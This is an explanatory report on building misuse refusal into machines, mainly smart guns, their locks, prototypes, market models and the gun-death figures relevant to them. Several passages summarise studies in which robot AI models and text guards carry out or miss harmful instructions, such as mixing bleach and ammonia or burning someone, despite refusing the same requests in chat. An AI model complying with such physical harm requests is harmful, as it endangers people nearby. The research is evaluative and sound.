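# Building refusal of misuse into robots, vehicles and other physical machines

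## What it means for a machine to refuse misuse

A smart gun, or personalised gun, is a firearm that fires only for users it recognises. It will not fire for a burglar who steals it, but it will fire if the lawful buyer, who is a recognised user, pulls the trigger while pointing it at a neighbour. The lock has worked correctly in both cases, because it checks only who is holding the gun.

Smart guns are one of several kinds of machines designed to refuse some commands from the person operating them. Some drones will not take off near an airport, some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath alcohol test, and roboticists are trying to make robots that refuse harmful orders. Engineers have worked on smart guns since the mid-1990s, but for most of that time Americans could not buy one. Three models were on sale by June 2026, according to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status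 of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), an annual report from the body that approves handguns for sale in that state.

### The four parts of a use restriction

A use restriction is a feature built into a machine that stops it from working unless a set condition holds. A refusal occurs when the restriction stops the machine from doing what its user asked. Every use restriction has a sensor, which measures something; a rule, which turns the measurement into a yes or a no; and a blocking mechanism, which physically or electrically prevents the action while the answer is no. Some also have an override, which lets someone make the machine act despite the restriction. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013), written for the US National Institute of Justice, describes much the same arrangement in guns, where an authentication mechanism drives a blocking mechanism, which may be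 a solenoid, a motor or a piezoelectric device (a part that changes shape under a voltage).

When the owner picks up the Biofire Smart Gun, a 9mm pistol for home defence, a fingerprint reader and an infrared face-recognition system both check for a match, and whichever finds one first unlocks the gun, according to SHOT Business' *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023). The gun compares the readings with stored records of up to five people the owner has enrolled, as Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric smart gun reaches pre-orders* reports. Infrared sensors in the grip then keep the gun armed for as long as the hand stays there, so the owner doesn't have to be identified again before each shot.

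When someone pulls the trigger of Biofire's pistol, an electronic circuit fires the round, and the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025) explains that the circuit does nothing without permission. Most earlier designs instead used a small actuator to pull a metal block out of the way of the firing mechanism before the trigger was pulled. Biofire's pistol fires for its owner but not for a thief, who doesn't match the authorized user. It also won't fire for an attacker who snatches it in a struggle, because it locks when it leaves the owner's hand.

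Members of the Maryland Handgun Roster Board noticed that police investigators could not test-fire a Biofire pistol, and that the company would be conceding that the lock can be bypassed if it supplied a way to do so. This slightly overstates the problem, since a key held by one company would not let just anyone open the lock. But whoever obtained that key could unlock every gun it works on.

### What a restriction can check

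Use restrictions differ most in the question they put to the world. There are roughly four such questions.

| What the machine checks | Example | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using it | A pistol that fires only for enrolled fingers or faces | A stored list of people |
| Where it is | A drone with a geofence, a stored boundary that limits where it will fly | Its own position and an up-to-date map |
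| How it is moving, or what state its operator is in | A car with an alcohol interlock, a device that keeps it from starting without a sober breath sample | A measurement, and the level at which that measurement means danger |
| What the use is for | A proposed gun that locks when software judges the shooting wrong | The user's intention, the people it affects, and which acts are permissible |

A restriction of the first kind is an identity lock, which checks only who is using the machine. It needs very little information, because the owner lists the permitted users once and events around the machine cannot make that list out of date.

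Location is harder because the relevant facts lie outside the machine and change. Someone has to decide which areas are closed, map them and get the map to the device. One patented gun design needs no map. It fires only after it has lain still for a long period, such as 24 hours, and then only for a few minutes after someone picks it up, so it is useless far from where its owner keeps it. Designers in this field often replace a fact that is hard to establish with one that a cheap sensor can measure.

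The third row depends on the same method. A breath test measures alcohol rather than fitness to drive, so an exhausted but sober driver will pass. To enforce the law, a speed limiter needs data on the limit for the road the vehicle is on. The ordering is only rough, since a switch that detects a fastened seat belt is simpler than a fingerprint reader.

To refuse misuse, a machine has to judge its user's purpose, which no sensor measures. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, proposed guns guarded by an AI that would lock them against a murderer and leave them working for the police. They say such an AI must be able to find out what the human intends and whether the act is forbidden or permissible. In their simulation, a theorem-proving program took less than a second on a laptop to show that an attacker's gun had to lock. That time covers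 only the reasoning, which starts from statements about who knows and intends what. A real gun would first have to work out those statements from what it could detect in a place such as a supermarket car park.

Current robots are far from refusing misuse, as Karne and Balaji (2026) show in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They tested vision-language-action models, AI systems that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. In a simulated kitchen, they kept the task the same and changed only the reason for it. For example, turning on a stove is harmless unless the purpose is to burn someone. One model, π0.5, completed 97% of runs with a harmless reason and 95 to 97% of runs with a harmful one. Karne and Balaji also tested three text guards, programs that screen an instruction before the robot receives it. When the wording only implied the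 harm, the guards flagged at most 6% of instructions, while human readers recognized the harmful intent in 82% of them. *HazardArena* (2026), a set of robot tests, pairs safe and unsafe tasks that require identical movements but involve different objects or scenes. A restriction that monitors only movements can't distinguish the safe task from the unsafe one.

### The stranger and the owner

Misuse can come from an unauthorised user, such as a thief, a child who finds the gun, or a suspect who grabs an officer's pistol. Makers have these cases in mind. Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US* lists the purposes of smart-gun features as avoiding accidental shootings by children, reducing suicides, protecting police from gun grabs and making lost or stolen guns useless.

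Misuse can also come from an authorised user with a bad purpose, because the machine is set to obey that person whatever they intend. A gun that checks its user's identity will still fire for an owner who means to commit murder or suicide. The check might prevent the suicide of a teenager who finds a parent's pistol, but not the parent's own. Better sensors don't solve this problem, because even a perfect fingerprint reader would accept the owner.

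The same limitation also blocks good uses. If a house guest picks up the gun to stop an intruder, it stays locked because nobody enrolled the guest's finger, even though the guest's purpose is lawful. Even with flawless parts, an identity lock allows misuse by people on its list and blocks good uses by everyone else. Its value depends on how often the people it excludes are the ones who would have done the harm, and that depends more on crime and households than on engineering. Restrictions of the second and third kinds have the same gap, since a sober driver who intends to run somebody down will pass any breath test.

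### Accidents, crimes and punishments

Refusal differs from accident prevention in that the machine goes against what its user asked for, though the two overlap and often share hardware. A smart gun refuses when it blocks a thief's shot, whereas a part that keeps a dropped pistol from firing only prevents an accident, since the owner didn't want a shot. A lock that stops a toddler from firing a gun does both, because the toddler squeezes the trigger without understanding what it does. The seat-belt interlock is another mixed case. In the 1970s, US regulators briefly required new cars not to start for unbelted occupants, which meant overruling competent adults for their own safety. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) recounts that the public complained of "Big Brotherism" and Congress forbade the requirement.

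Criminal law leaves a person able to commit a forbidden act and punishes them afterwards. Rich says ordinary law enforcement tells people they "shouldn't" do something, while a built-in block means they "can't". Criminologists have tended to treat smart guns as less absolute than that. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists them, along with steering-column locks, among the ways to increase the effort a crime takes. Rich wants to distinguish blocks from extra effort, which works by persuading a rational offender to give up, because a block doesn't depend on persuasion. In practice, the same smart gun can be either, because a thief with tools and a free afternoon can get past it but someone who needs a weapon in the next ten seconds can't.

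A machine that blocks an offense also can't allow for a good excuse, as a court could for a driver who broke the speed limit to escape an attacker. Rich lists the loss of beneficial lawbreaking among the drawbacks of making crimes impossible, and limits the analysis to mandates, which are laws that require a use restriction. A law requiring bars on every window is far more likely to work than one homeowner's choice to fit them, but it is also far more intrusive.

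### Hardware-level restrictions

People who want a restriction to last often ask for it at the "hardware level". Anyone who can change a machine's program can change a restriction set in software. A hardware-level restriction is built into the physical parts, so the machine cannot perform the action unless a particular pin moves or circuit closes. Removing it takes tools and access to the inside of the machine.

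The term describes where the restriction sits, not how strong it is. The gunmaker FN Manufacturing built a prototype with an electrically controlled blocking pin, and Greene records that a blunt blow could override the pin and let an unauthorised user fire. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board worried that someone could tamper with the circuit in Biofire's electronically fired pistol to skip the identity check or make the pistol fire automatically. It pointed to paintball guns, whose owners can readily buy replacement circuit boards that make them fire automatically. Bringsjord and colleagues propose to guard against hackers by putting a machine's ethics at an "immutable hardware level", though they grant that the problem needs a longer discussion. A restriction in hardware can still be overridden, as FN's pin could.

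### Machines that choose their own movements

When a person fires a gun, the person makes every movement and the gun can only allow or block the last step. An autonomous robot receives an order and works out the movements itself, so it has to interpret the order. That ability does not guarantee that it will refuse a harmful order, even though the AI models behind many chatbots already decline to write dangerous text.

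Models that refuse an unsafe request in text often comply when they control a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models the same five unsafe requests, first as text and then with control of a two-armed robot. One request was to pour containers labelled ammonia and bleach into a single cup. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18 to 25% when they controlled the robot in simulation. On the physical robot, six models directing the position of the gripper refused 18% of 612 trials; three of them, tested again with control of the individual joints, refused 41%. Only one of the five requests, to stab a baby doll, is directly harmful. A user could make the other four in ignorance, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, so part of the gap concerns spotting accidents rather than refusing misuse. The models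 had the relevant knowledge, because they bring up pressure, explosion and flammability when someone asks them about the burner request in text. They mentioned none of these in the 174 physical burner runs where they complied.

The consequences also differ. Someone who is refused a recipe by a chatbot can look elsewhere but must still do the mixing, which a robot that complied would do for them. A chatbot can also stop mid-sentence without harm, whereas a robot arm that stops halfway may drop what it is holding, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They also point out that a robot model that declines a task from its starting position may still complete it when it takes over partway through. One check at the start is therefore not enough, but current models mostly check only then. Of the 214 safety refusals that Sun and colleagues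 saw on the real robot, 12 came after the task was under way.

Some robot models cannot refuse at all. The vision-language-action models that Karne and Balaji tested output only movements, so the sensor, the rule and the block all have to be outside them.

### Two tests

Any use restriction, whether on a gun or a robot, is judged by how much misuse it stops and how much legitimate use it blocks. Greene lays out the four possible results of a trigger pull, according to whether the gun fires and whether it should have. The two errors are a missed misuse, in which the machine permits a use that its restriction should have refused, and a wrongful refusal, in which it refuses a legitimate use.

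Either test is trivial to pass alone. A gun with a welded barrel stops all misuse, and an ordinary pistol with no lock never wrongly refuses anybody. Karne and Balaji's second robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, carried out kitchen tasks in 19 of 20 runs when the instruction gave no reason. When a sentence giving a reason was added, the model could not cope with the extra text and failed all 560 runs, whether the reason was harmful or innocent. It would have ranked as the safest robot in the study if only stopped misuse counted. The text guards showed a less extreme trade-off. At settings that flagged 1 to 3% of harmless robot instructions, they still let through 50 to 90% of the runs with implied harm. Getting most of the guards to let through less than half of those runs meant flagging about 10% of the harmless instructions.

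The second test should compare a machine with the same machine without the restriction, because machines also fail for ordinary reasons. Dawn reports that a Biofire prototype twice failed to fire in a demonstration for Reuters, and that the company's chief executive blamed the mechanical parts rather than the electronics. In 1996, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories used a survey of police to draw up a similar requirement that smart technology must not significantly reduce a gun's reliability compared with existing firearms.

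Counting refusals misses some of the uses a machine loses. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board considered Biofire's pistol too large, too heavy and too dependent on charging for police duty or for carrying outside the home, and those uses are lost before anyone tries to fire it. Misuse is just as hard to count, since a thief whom one gun refuses may pick up another.

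## How guns that recognise their owner work

A gun can recognise its owner by something the owner wears or by the owner's body. The worn object, called a token, is usually a ring, watch or wristband containing a small radio tag. The bodily features, called biometrics, include a fingerprint, a face and the way a hand presses on the grip. Both kinds of check need a battery and must finish in about the time a person takes to pick up the gun and aim.

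### Rings, watches and wristbands

iGun Technology, a subsidiary of the Mossberg gunmaking group, developed a shotgun in 1998 that shows how a token works. The user wears a ring with a passive tag, which has no battery and draws its power from the reader's radio field. When the user takes hold of the stock, the hand presses a lever that switches on the electronics. The gun sends out a radio signal with a range of at most two inches, and the ring replies with a code. If the code is right, the gun asks for a second one, and if that matches too, it unblocks the trigger with a soft click. All of this takes less than a quarter of a second, Greene reports. The gun locks again when the user lets go or the ring moves out of range.

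Tokens have an advantage over fingerprint readers because radio signals pass through gloves. But the owner has to be wearing the token, and someone who reaches for a gun in the dark may not quickly find the bracelet, as the National Academy of Engineering pointed out in *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns* in 2005. A short-range ring also has to be on the hand that holds the gun. Because the gun checks for the ring rather than the person, it will fire for anyone who steals both. A maker can add a PIN to prevent that, but this adds a step before the owner can fire.

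FN Manufacturing, the American arm of the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal, began with a token worn on the body that communicated by ultrasound. Ultrasound is good at judging distance, but it is highly directional, so the device had to sit in the right place. FN switched to radio, and in 2004 it agreed with VeriChip to study a tag that could go under the user's skin. It finally chose a ring. To let a shooter change hands, FN made the pistol wait one second after the shooter let go before starting a new check. During that second, the pistol would presumably fire for anybody else who grabbed it.

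### Fingerprints, faces and grips

A fingerprint gun has a sensor where a finger naturally rests, and it unlocks if the print matches one in its memory. The owner doesn't need a separate token that could be lost or left in another room. Gloves are an obvious problem, and the National Academy of Engineering noted that police officers wear them in cold weather and to protect against knives and dirty needles. It also raised the case of an officer who picks up a fallen colleague's gun to keep fighting. A police force could allow for this with tokens, since one ring can work several guns, but with fingerprints it would have to enrol every officer who might need the weapon.

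A finger may also shift on the sensor while the gun is in use. Safe Gun Technology, a company in Georgia, dealt with this in a prototype shotgun by checking the print only once. The shotgun then stayed armed while a hand pressed on the grip, and locked again if the pressure stopped for more than a second.

Biofire's pistol, which also stays armed while someone holds it, unlocks by fingerprint or face recognition. The fingerprint sensor sits under the middle finger of one hand, so the company sells left-handed and right-handed versions. If a glove or blood covers that finger, the infrared sensor at the back of the gun can identify the owner's face instead, according to Gun Digest's *The Biofire Smart Gun*, a preview whose author had seen the gun only by video call. The author had seen it recognise people wearing glasses, but couldn't say how well the sensors would work when soaked. Two sensors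 fail together less often than one fails alone, but the gun would stay locked for a gloved owner whose face is out of the sensor's view.

Grip recognition needs no extra action from the user, because everybody who fires a pistol has to squeeze it. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands covered the handle of a mock pistol with a grid of 44 by 44 pressure sensors and recorded how police officers and untrained people held it. They wanted the gun to refuse its rightful user only once in 10,000 tries and were willing to let it accept one stranger in ten to achieve this, but they still missed the target. Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology measured how the pressure changes during the first half-second of a trigger pull, on the theory that the movement is as personal as handwriting. In 2013 Greene found no sign that biometrics specialists widely accepted either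 method.

### Blocking the shot

In an ordinary pistol, pulling the trigger moves linked parts that release a hammer or striker, and a firing pin then hits the cartridge. The simplest lock blocks this movement. In Colt's prototype, a miniature motor turned a screw that drove a bar into the path of the trigger. However, someone can pull a blocked trigger hard enough to damage the block. FN avoided this by disconnecting part of the linkage, so that the trigger of a locked gun moved freely and did nothing. Safe Gun Technology split the firing pin in two, and in a locked gun the hammer fell on the disabled half.

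A sharp knock can also defeat a block by moving the blocking part. Many designs use a solenoid, a coil that moves a metal plunger when current flows through it, and a jolt may also move the plunger. iGun fitted two solenoids to its shotgun so that shaking the gun would not free the trigger.

Moving metal also takes power. The New Jersey institute's first solenoid drew about five watts and emptied a 9-volt battery in around ten shots. The engineers replaced the solenoid with a spring made of Nitinol, an alloy that returns to a set shape when it warms up. With the spring, a battery lasted more than 100 shots.

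Electronic firing, as in Biofire's pistol, removes the mechanical link, so the trigger becomes a switch. In *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer*, Kloepfer (2025), Biofire's founder and chief executive, told a Massachusetts commission on firearm technology that the electronics take less than a thousandth of a second to determine whether to release the striker. He argues that electronic firing also makes the gun harder to convert, since there is no separate lock to remove. Maryland's board was less confident that the electronics would resist tampering.

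Kloepfer's claim that this is the world's first electronic fire control system in a handgun is true only in a narrow sense. By 2005 Smith & Wesson had reportedly fired more than 60,000 rounds from electronic prototypes, and the Australian company Metal Storm had built a seven-shot pistol with no mechanical firing. Both used special ammunition that an electrical signal sets off, whereas Biofire's version keeps a striker.

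All of these designs need a rule for what happens when the battery dies. A fail-closed gun stops working when its lock fails, while a fail-open gun keeps working for anyone. iGun's shotgun fails closed, so the company gave it a battery meant to last ten years and a warning beep that it says starts at least a year before the power runs out. Safe Gun Technology's prototype also fails closed. A red light comes on when 20 to 30 unlockings remain, and if the battery dies, the user can unlock the gun by holding a 9-volt battery against an outside contact.

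FN's pistol, by contrast, stayed ready to fire after a recognised user put it down. The electronics disconnected the trigger only if the next person to pick it up had no ring. This saved power, because the gun did nothing between uses by the same owner. On that description, though, a flat battery would leave the pistol unlocked.

### The prototypes the US government paid for

Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, the National Institute of Justice spent more than $11.1 million on smart-gun research. A sister agency added about $1.5 million to continue one of the projects. The programme began as a response to suspects grabbing officers' pistols. Three of the larger grants went to established gunmakers, but none of the guns developed under the programme went on sale.

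Colt had already spent $1 million of its own when it received $500,079 in 1997. Its pistol exchanged coded magnetic signals with a wristband, because a fluctuating magnetic field is harder to interfere with than radio. Recognition worked well but took half a second, twice as long as Colt had hoped. But Colt had not hardened some load-bearing parts of the blocking mechanism, and test firing damaged both prototypes, one beyond repair. The institute had planned to buy 20 more pistols for trials at two police academies, but Colt stopped work in 2000. Greene attributes this to a corporate decision, and the National Academy of Engineering attributes it to a lack of further funding.

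Smith & Wesson received the largest grant, $3,673,361 between 2000 and 2005. It first tried a PIN, then fingerprints, and then worked with Lumidigm on a sensor that identifies people by how their skin reflects light. It planned to deliver 50 prototypes for testing but delivered two, because it could not get the electronics to work reliably inside a pistol.

FN got further with $2,606,156. It built four pistols that recognised a ring, and fired 1,500 rounds from three of them. About 600 rounds into the first test, one pistol began to fire for someone without a ring. A screw had come loose from the grip and lodged against the part that disconnected the trigger. FN glued the screws in place, and the fault did not recur in the remaining rounds.

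FN wanted its pistols to recognise the right user at least 99.95% of the time. It recorded no errors in 150 checks, but that is too few to show very much. A pistol that failed to recognise its owner once in every 100 tries would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing 150 checks without an error. FN's final report also described erratic behaviour when users moved too quickly for the lock, which needed more than 600 milliseconds to recognise them, a problem in a weapon people draw in a hurry. FN concluded that the design needed more engineering, but no funding followed.

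The New Jersey Institute of Technology received $1 million from the state in 1999 to develop its grip sensor, and later about $4 million in federal funds. Its first three prototypes could fire a single shot and had no lock, only a light that showed whether a lock would have allowed the shot. A later version with a working lock fired more than 750 rounds of training ammunition. The institute reported that, in a small group of volunteers, the sensor recognised authorised users about 97% of the time and rejected 98% of other people. By 2013 the institute was working with an Army weapons laboratory and aiming for one failure in 1,000, counting both recognition errors and ordinary jams.

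The best results came from the iGun shotgun, which the company developed with its own money before receiving federal support for testing in 2000. iGun says that the gun passed a 3,000-round endurance test with buckshot and failed only once in further company tests, when mud jammed the ordinary moving parts. A shotgun has more room for electronics than a pistol, and iGun had designed the lock and the gun together. The company then hired a marketing firm, which found that people liked the idea of a personalised gun but few wanted to own one. iGun had parts for about 50 shotguns when it shelved the project, and by 2013 the only owners were a few of the people who had developed the gun.

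### The Armatix iP1

The German company Armatix also designed its gun around the lock. The iP1 is a .22 calibre pistol that holds ten rounds and works with a wristwatch called the iW1. The owner types a five-digit code into the watch and chooses how long the permission lasts, from one to eight hours. The watch then sends a radio signal to the pistol, which fires only while it is within 15 inches of the watch. A light on the pistol shows green when it is ready to fire and red when it isn't. If the owner puts the gun down and walks off, it locks, and it unlocks when the watch comes back into range.

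Because of the code, a thief who takes both the watch and the pistol cannot use them once the permission runs out, but an owner who wakes to a noise may have to put on the watch and enter five digits. The 15-inch range lets the owner fire with either hand, but an attacker wrestling for the pistol could easily hold it that close to the owner's wrist. iGun's ring has a range of two inches, which leaves an attacker much less room.

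The pistol and the watch both need batteries, and the owner has to synchronise the two devices after changing them. When Maryland's police laboratory tested the iP1 in 2013, the testers had some difficulty with this step but solved it, and the pistol then fired its first 20 rounds without a malfunction. It also passed California's firing test, which allows up to six malfunctions in 600 rounds. These tests show that the iP1 worked as a pistol, but they provide little evidence of whether a nervous owner could fire it or whether its lock would stop a determined thief. A security researcher defeated the lock in 2017.

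Armatix said it had sold the iP1 in Europe and Asia. When it tried to sell the gun in the United States, it faced New Jersey's smart-gun law and opposition to that law.

### The three pistols on sale in 2026

The three smart guns on sale by June 2026 are all 9mm pistols from small companies. The prices below come from the Maryland Handgun Roster Board, and the battery figures from the makers.

| Pistol | What it recognises | Price | Power | Main intended use |
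|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | A fingerprint or a face | From $1,499 | Built-in battery that lasts months between charges | Home defence |
| LodeStar LNK9 | A fingerprint or PIN | $994.99 | Built-in battery; daily charging advised, or five days in "deep sleep" | Home defence |
| Free State Sentry | A radio tag in a ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | Rechargeable battery in the magazine | Prisoner transport |

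Biofire's dock charges the pistol and lets the owner enrol other users, but stores none of their data. The gun has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or other radio, which Kloepfer says protects it from remote access. He also says the keys that encrypt users' fingerprint and face data never leave the gun, so even Biofire cannot read the data.

Biofire took longer than it first expected to get the pistol to buyers. According to Gun Digest's preview, the company planned to begin shipping by the end of 2023, the year it opened orders. In April 2025 Kloepfer described 2024 as a year of final testing and limited production, and said Biofire was moving to full production to fill thousands of pre-orders. The company has not disclosed how many pistols it has sold.

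LodeStar changed its design before releasing its gun. An earlier model, the LS9, used grip sensors and a radio tag. The LNK9 has a fingerprint sensor in the grip, a PIN pad and a Bluetooth connection, and it cost $979.99 at launch, according to Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*. Kloepfer sees Biofire's lack of a PIN as an advantage, since a child can watch a parent enter one. The battery may be the more practical difference, because people who keep a pistol for emergencies can go months without touching it, and an owner who forgets to charge the LNK9 for a week could find it dead.

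Maryland's board examined two samples of the LNK9 and approved it unanimously on 3 June 2026, according to the minutes filed with the Maryland State Police's *Presiding Officer's Written Statement for Closing a Meeting*. The pistol was due to join the state's list of permitted handguns on 26 July unless someone objected. At the same meeting, the board passed its annual report on smart guns, which still describes the LNK9 as awaiting a decision. Approval means a pistol meets the state's general criteria for handguns. The board says in the annual report that its 2024 approval of Biofire's pistol did not endorse the technology or mean that the gun was safer or better than any other.

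The Sentry is the simplest of the three. Its maker, a Kansas company formerly called SmartGunz, adds a radio lock to a 1911, a pistol design more than a century old. SmartGunz offered the first version in 2021 for $2,995. Its tag was in a glove, and the user had to wear the glove while pressing a safety catch on the grip. The company later moved the tag to a ring. Each ring works with one pistol, and the user can recharge the battery by cable or on a wireless pad, according to GunsAmerica's *SmartGunz 1911 Sentry Being Field-Tested by LEOs* (2022). In November 2024, the company signed its first deal to sell the gun to the public, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Baldwin City firearms company reaches deal to begin selling its first product*.

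A ring suits prisoner transport better than a gun kept in the bedroom. Officers can put the ring on before the job starts, and they work within reach of people who might try to take the gun. The company says that six law enforcement organisations have finished trials of the Sentry (*Free State Firearms, LLC announces completion of LE beta testing*, Police1). In spring 2026 it announced that a Texas sheriff's office was using the pistol to move prisoners (*Texas Sheriff’s Office Deploys RFID-Based User-Authenticated Firearm for Prisoner Transport Operations*, Police Magazine, 2026). Maryland's board has not tested the Sentry, but it considers the pistol's radio lock too basic to tie the gun firmly to one person.

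Outsiders have had only brief contact with the newest guns. According to WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition*, Kloepfer fired the pistol and put it down in a demonstration for NPR at Biofire's own range, and it stayed locked when a reporter tried it. That shows that the lock distinguished between two people once, in good conditions. In *Are You Going to Buy Biofire’s Smart Gun?*, Sim (2025) described firing the pistol at a trade show. Bearing Arms' *The Real Issue With Smart Guns That Media Keeps Missing* (2025), whose author is openly hostile to smart guns, reports that Biofire said in 2023 it would not send pistols to firearms journalists for review. The Maryland board knows of no public study of the technology since Greene's in 2013, which involved no physical testing and predates all three pistols.

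## Which misuse an identity lock can prevent

The argument for identity locks assumes that unauthorised users cause a substantial share of the harm, that the lock stops them, and that they don't then find another way to cause it. The benefit is the product of the three corresponding fractions. If unauthorised users cause a tenth of the harm, the lock stops nine in ten of them, and half of those it stops find another way, locking every machine would remove only 4.5% of the harm.

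### Who fired, and whose gun it was

Gunshot injuries killed 44,447 people in the United States in 2024. *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* (Gramlich, 2026) breaks down this total using death records from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Kind of death | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths an identity lock might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 27,593 | Those in which the person used somebody else's gun |
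| Homicide | 15,364 | Those committed with a stolen or snatched gun |
| Shooting involving law enforcement | 636 | Very few, since officers are authorised users of their own guns |
| Accident | 450 | Those in which the shooter was not an authorised user, often a child |
| Undetermined | 404 | Some, but the circumstances are unclear |

These categories don't show who owned the gun, so that information has to come from smaller studies. *Who owned the gun in firearm suicides of men, women, and youth* (2022) covers deaths from 2015 to 2017 in five states where the owner could be identified in more than 80% of cases. Among men, 88% had used their own gun. Among women, 52% had used their own and 32% a partner's. Among children, 79% had used a family member's gun.

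Those proportions allow a rough national estimate. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2019) found that men are 6.5 times as likely as women to die by gun suicide, so about 24,000 men and 3,700 women would have died this way in 2024. If the five states were typical, about 4,600 of these people, or one in six, used someone else's gun. A lock would stop fewer than that, because some of them would have been authorised users. Kloepfer gives a spouse as the first example of someone the owner of a Biofire pistol might enrol.

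The case is stronger for teenagers. Sofia Chaudhary of Emory University reported preliminary findings on 1,021 gun suicides by people aged 10 to 24 (American Academy of Pediatrics, *Guns used in suicide were often stored unlocked and loaded*, 2025). More than half of those aged 10 to 17 had used a parent's gun (Children's Hospital Association, *Unsecure Storage Leads to Child Suicide Deaths*, 2025). Among those aged 18 to 24, 69% had used their own gun and only 14% a parent's (Fox 13, 2025). Of the guns that came from parents, 67% had been unlocked and 78% loaded.

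An ordinary safe or trigger lock would also keep a teenager from a parent's gun, if the parent used it. But parents often misjudge whether their child can get at a gun. In *Parent and Adolescent Reports of Adolescent Access to Household Firearms*, 70% of parents said their child could not do so without help. Yet 22% of those parents' teenagers said they could reach a loaded gun within five minutes, and another 15% said they could within an hour. A pistol that locks whenever its owner lets go does not depend on the parent remembering to lock it or judging correctly whether the teenager can reach it.

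*Unload, Lock and Separate* (2024), a guide to gun storage, cites an estimate that ordinary locks could prevent a third of youth gun suicides and accidental gun deaths, or 251 deaths in a year. The estimate assumes that half of the households with children and an unlocked gun would begin locking all their guns. It implies about 750 such deaths a year, less than 2% of all gun deaths in 2024.

In *Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths* (2003), Vernick, O'Brien and colleagues examined records of all 117 accidental and undetermined gun deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee from 1991 to 1998. Using a set of coding rules, they estimated that a personalised gun would have prevented 43 of them, or 37%. Their national figure of 442 preventable deaths in 2000 is too high for personalised guns alone, because it also counts deaths preventable by two other devices, one that shows when a gun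 is loaded and one that keeps it from firing when the magazine is out.

Applying the 37% to the 854 accidental and undetermined deaths of 2024 gives a little over 300, assuming a working lock on every gun in the country and a mix of cases like that of the 1990s. Locks look most useful against children's accidents. *Unintentional Firearm Injury Deaths Among Children and Adolescents Aged 0–17 Years*, which covers 2003 to 2021, found that two-thirds of these deaths happened while someone was playing with a gun or showing it to others. Where investigators knew how the gun had been stored, it was unlocked in 76% of cases, and in more than 95% when the victim was five or younger. Locks look less useful against adults' accidents. *Unintentional firearm deaths in the United States 2005–2015* notes that these often happen while people are drinking or hunting, and a lock would not stop an authorised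 user who is drunk or careless.

The largest unknown is how many homicides a lock would prevent. Kloepfer cites a federal finding that nearly 95% of the stolen guns that investigators traced came from private citizens. This supports putting locks on guns kept at home, but it doesn't show how many of the 15,364 homicides involved a stolen gun. A lock also wouldn't stop someone who bought a smart gun second-hand from an owner willing to enrol the buyer.

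Gun grabs, the reason for the government's original research programme, cause few deaths. Police Magazine counts at least 51 officers killed with their own guns between 2000 and 2010, four in 2011 and one in 2013. The FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026) reports 43 officers killed with any gun in 2025, so a lock on police pistols could have saved at most 43 officers that year. A police force might still want the lock, because its officers bear all of this risk.

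Kloepfer acknowledges most of these limits. He told the Massachusetts commission that Biofire's product "does not inhibit individuals who are legally able to purchase firearms" from buying one to do harm, and he presents it as a way to reduce children's accidents and teenagers' suicides. He also began his testimony by saying that suicides and accidents make up around 60% of gun deaths. That figure is correct, but it makes the lock's potential look larger than it is, because most of those deaths are of adults who shot themselves with their own guns.

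### Whether the lock holds, and what people do next

A lock that stops an attacker in a struggle may still fail against a thief with time and tools. A teenager who lives with the gun also has months to learn the PIN or find where a parent leaves the ring. The lock is therefore most reliable against small children and attackers in a struggle, who account for few deaths, and least reliable against thieves.

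A toddler who cannot fire a locked pistol will not go looking for another weapon, though an unlocked gun in the house would be just as dangerous. A suicidal teenager might turn to another method, but other methods are much less deadly. The Joint Economic Committee says about 85% of people who attempt suicide with a gun die, compared with about 5% of those who use other methods. *Carrying Firearms and Suicide Risk Among Adolescents* (Lindsey, Brooks Stephens and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for guns above 90%.

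The comparison may overstate the lock's benefit, since people who choose a gun may be more determined to die than people who choose pills. But if they were determined enough to switch to an equally deadly method, places with fewer guns should have more suicides by other means. A comparison of US states summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health found that states with more guns had more suicides overall, while suicides by other means were unrelated to gun ownership. State averages can't show what any one person would have done, but they suggest that many people would not find an equally deadly substitute.

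Switching to another gun is a bigger problem. About a quarter of gun suicides in the five-state study involved a gun other than a handgun, and all three smart guns now on sale are pistols. A robber can also look for an unlocked gun, which criminologists call displacement. Nobody has measured displacement for smart guns, because so few people own them, but researchers have measured it for cars.

### Engine immobilisers

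An electronic engine immobiliser keeps a car from starting unless the right key is in the ignition, so a thief cannot hot-wire it. The key is a token, like a smart gun's ring. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% to 100% between 1994 and 1998.

Comparing thefts of cars with and without immobilisers would be misleading, because the cars that have them are newer and a car's age affects its risk of theft. To get round this, van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008 for 24 models. The EU rule applied according to when a car was built, not how attractive it was to thieves, and manufacturers made the device standard in different models in different years. This let the researchers separate the device's effect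 from other influences with an equation of this form:

ln(theft rate) = β × immobiliser + effects of model, age, calendar year and year of manufacture

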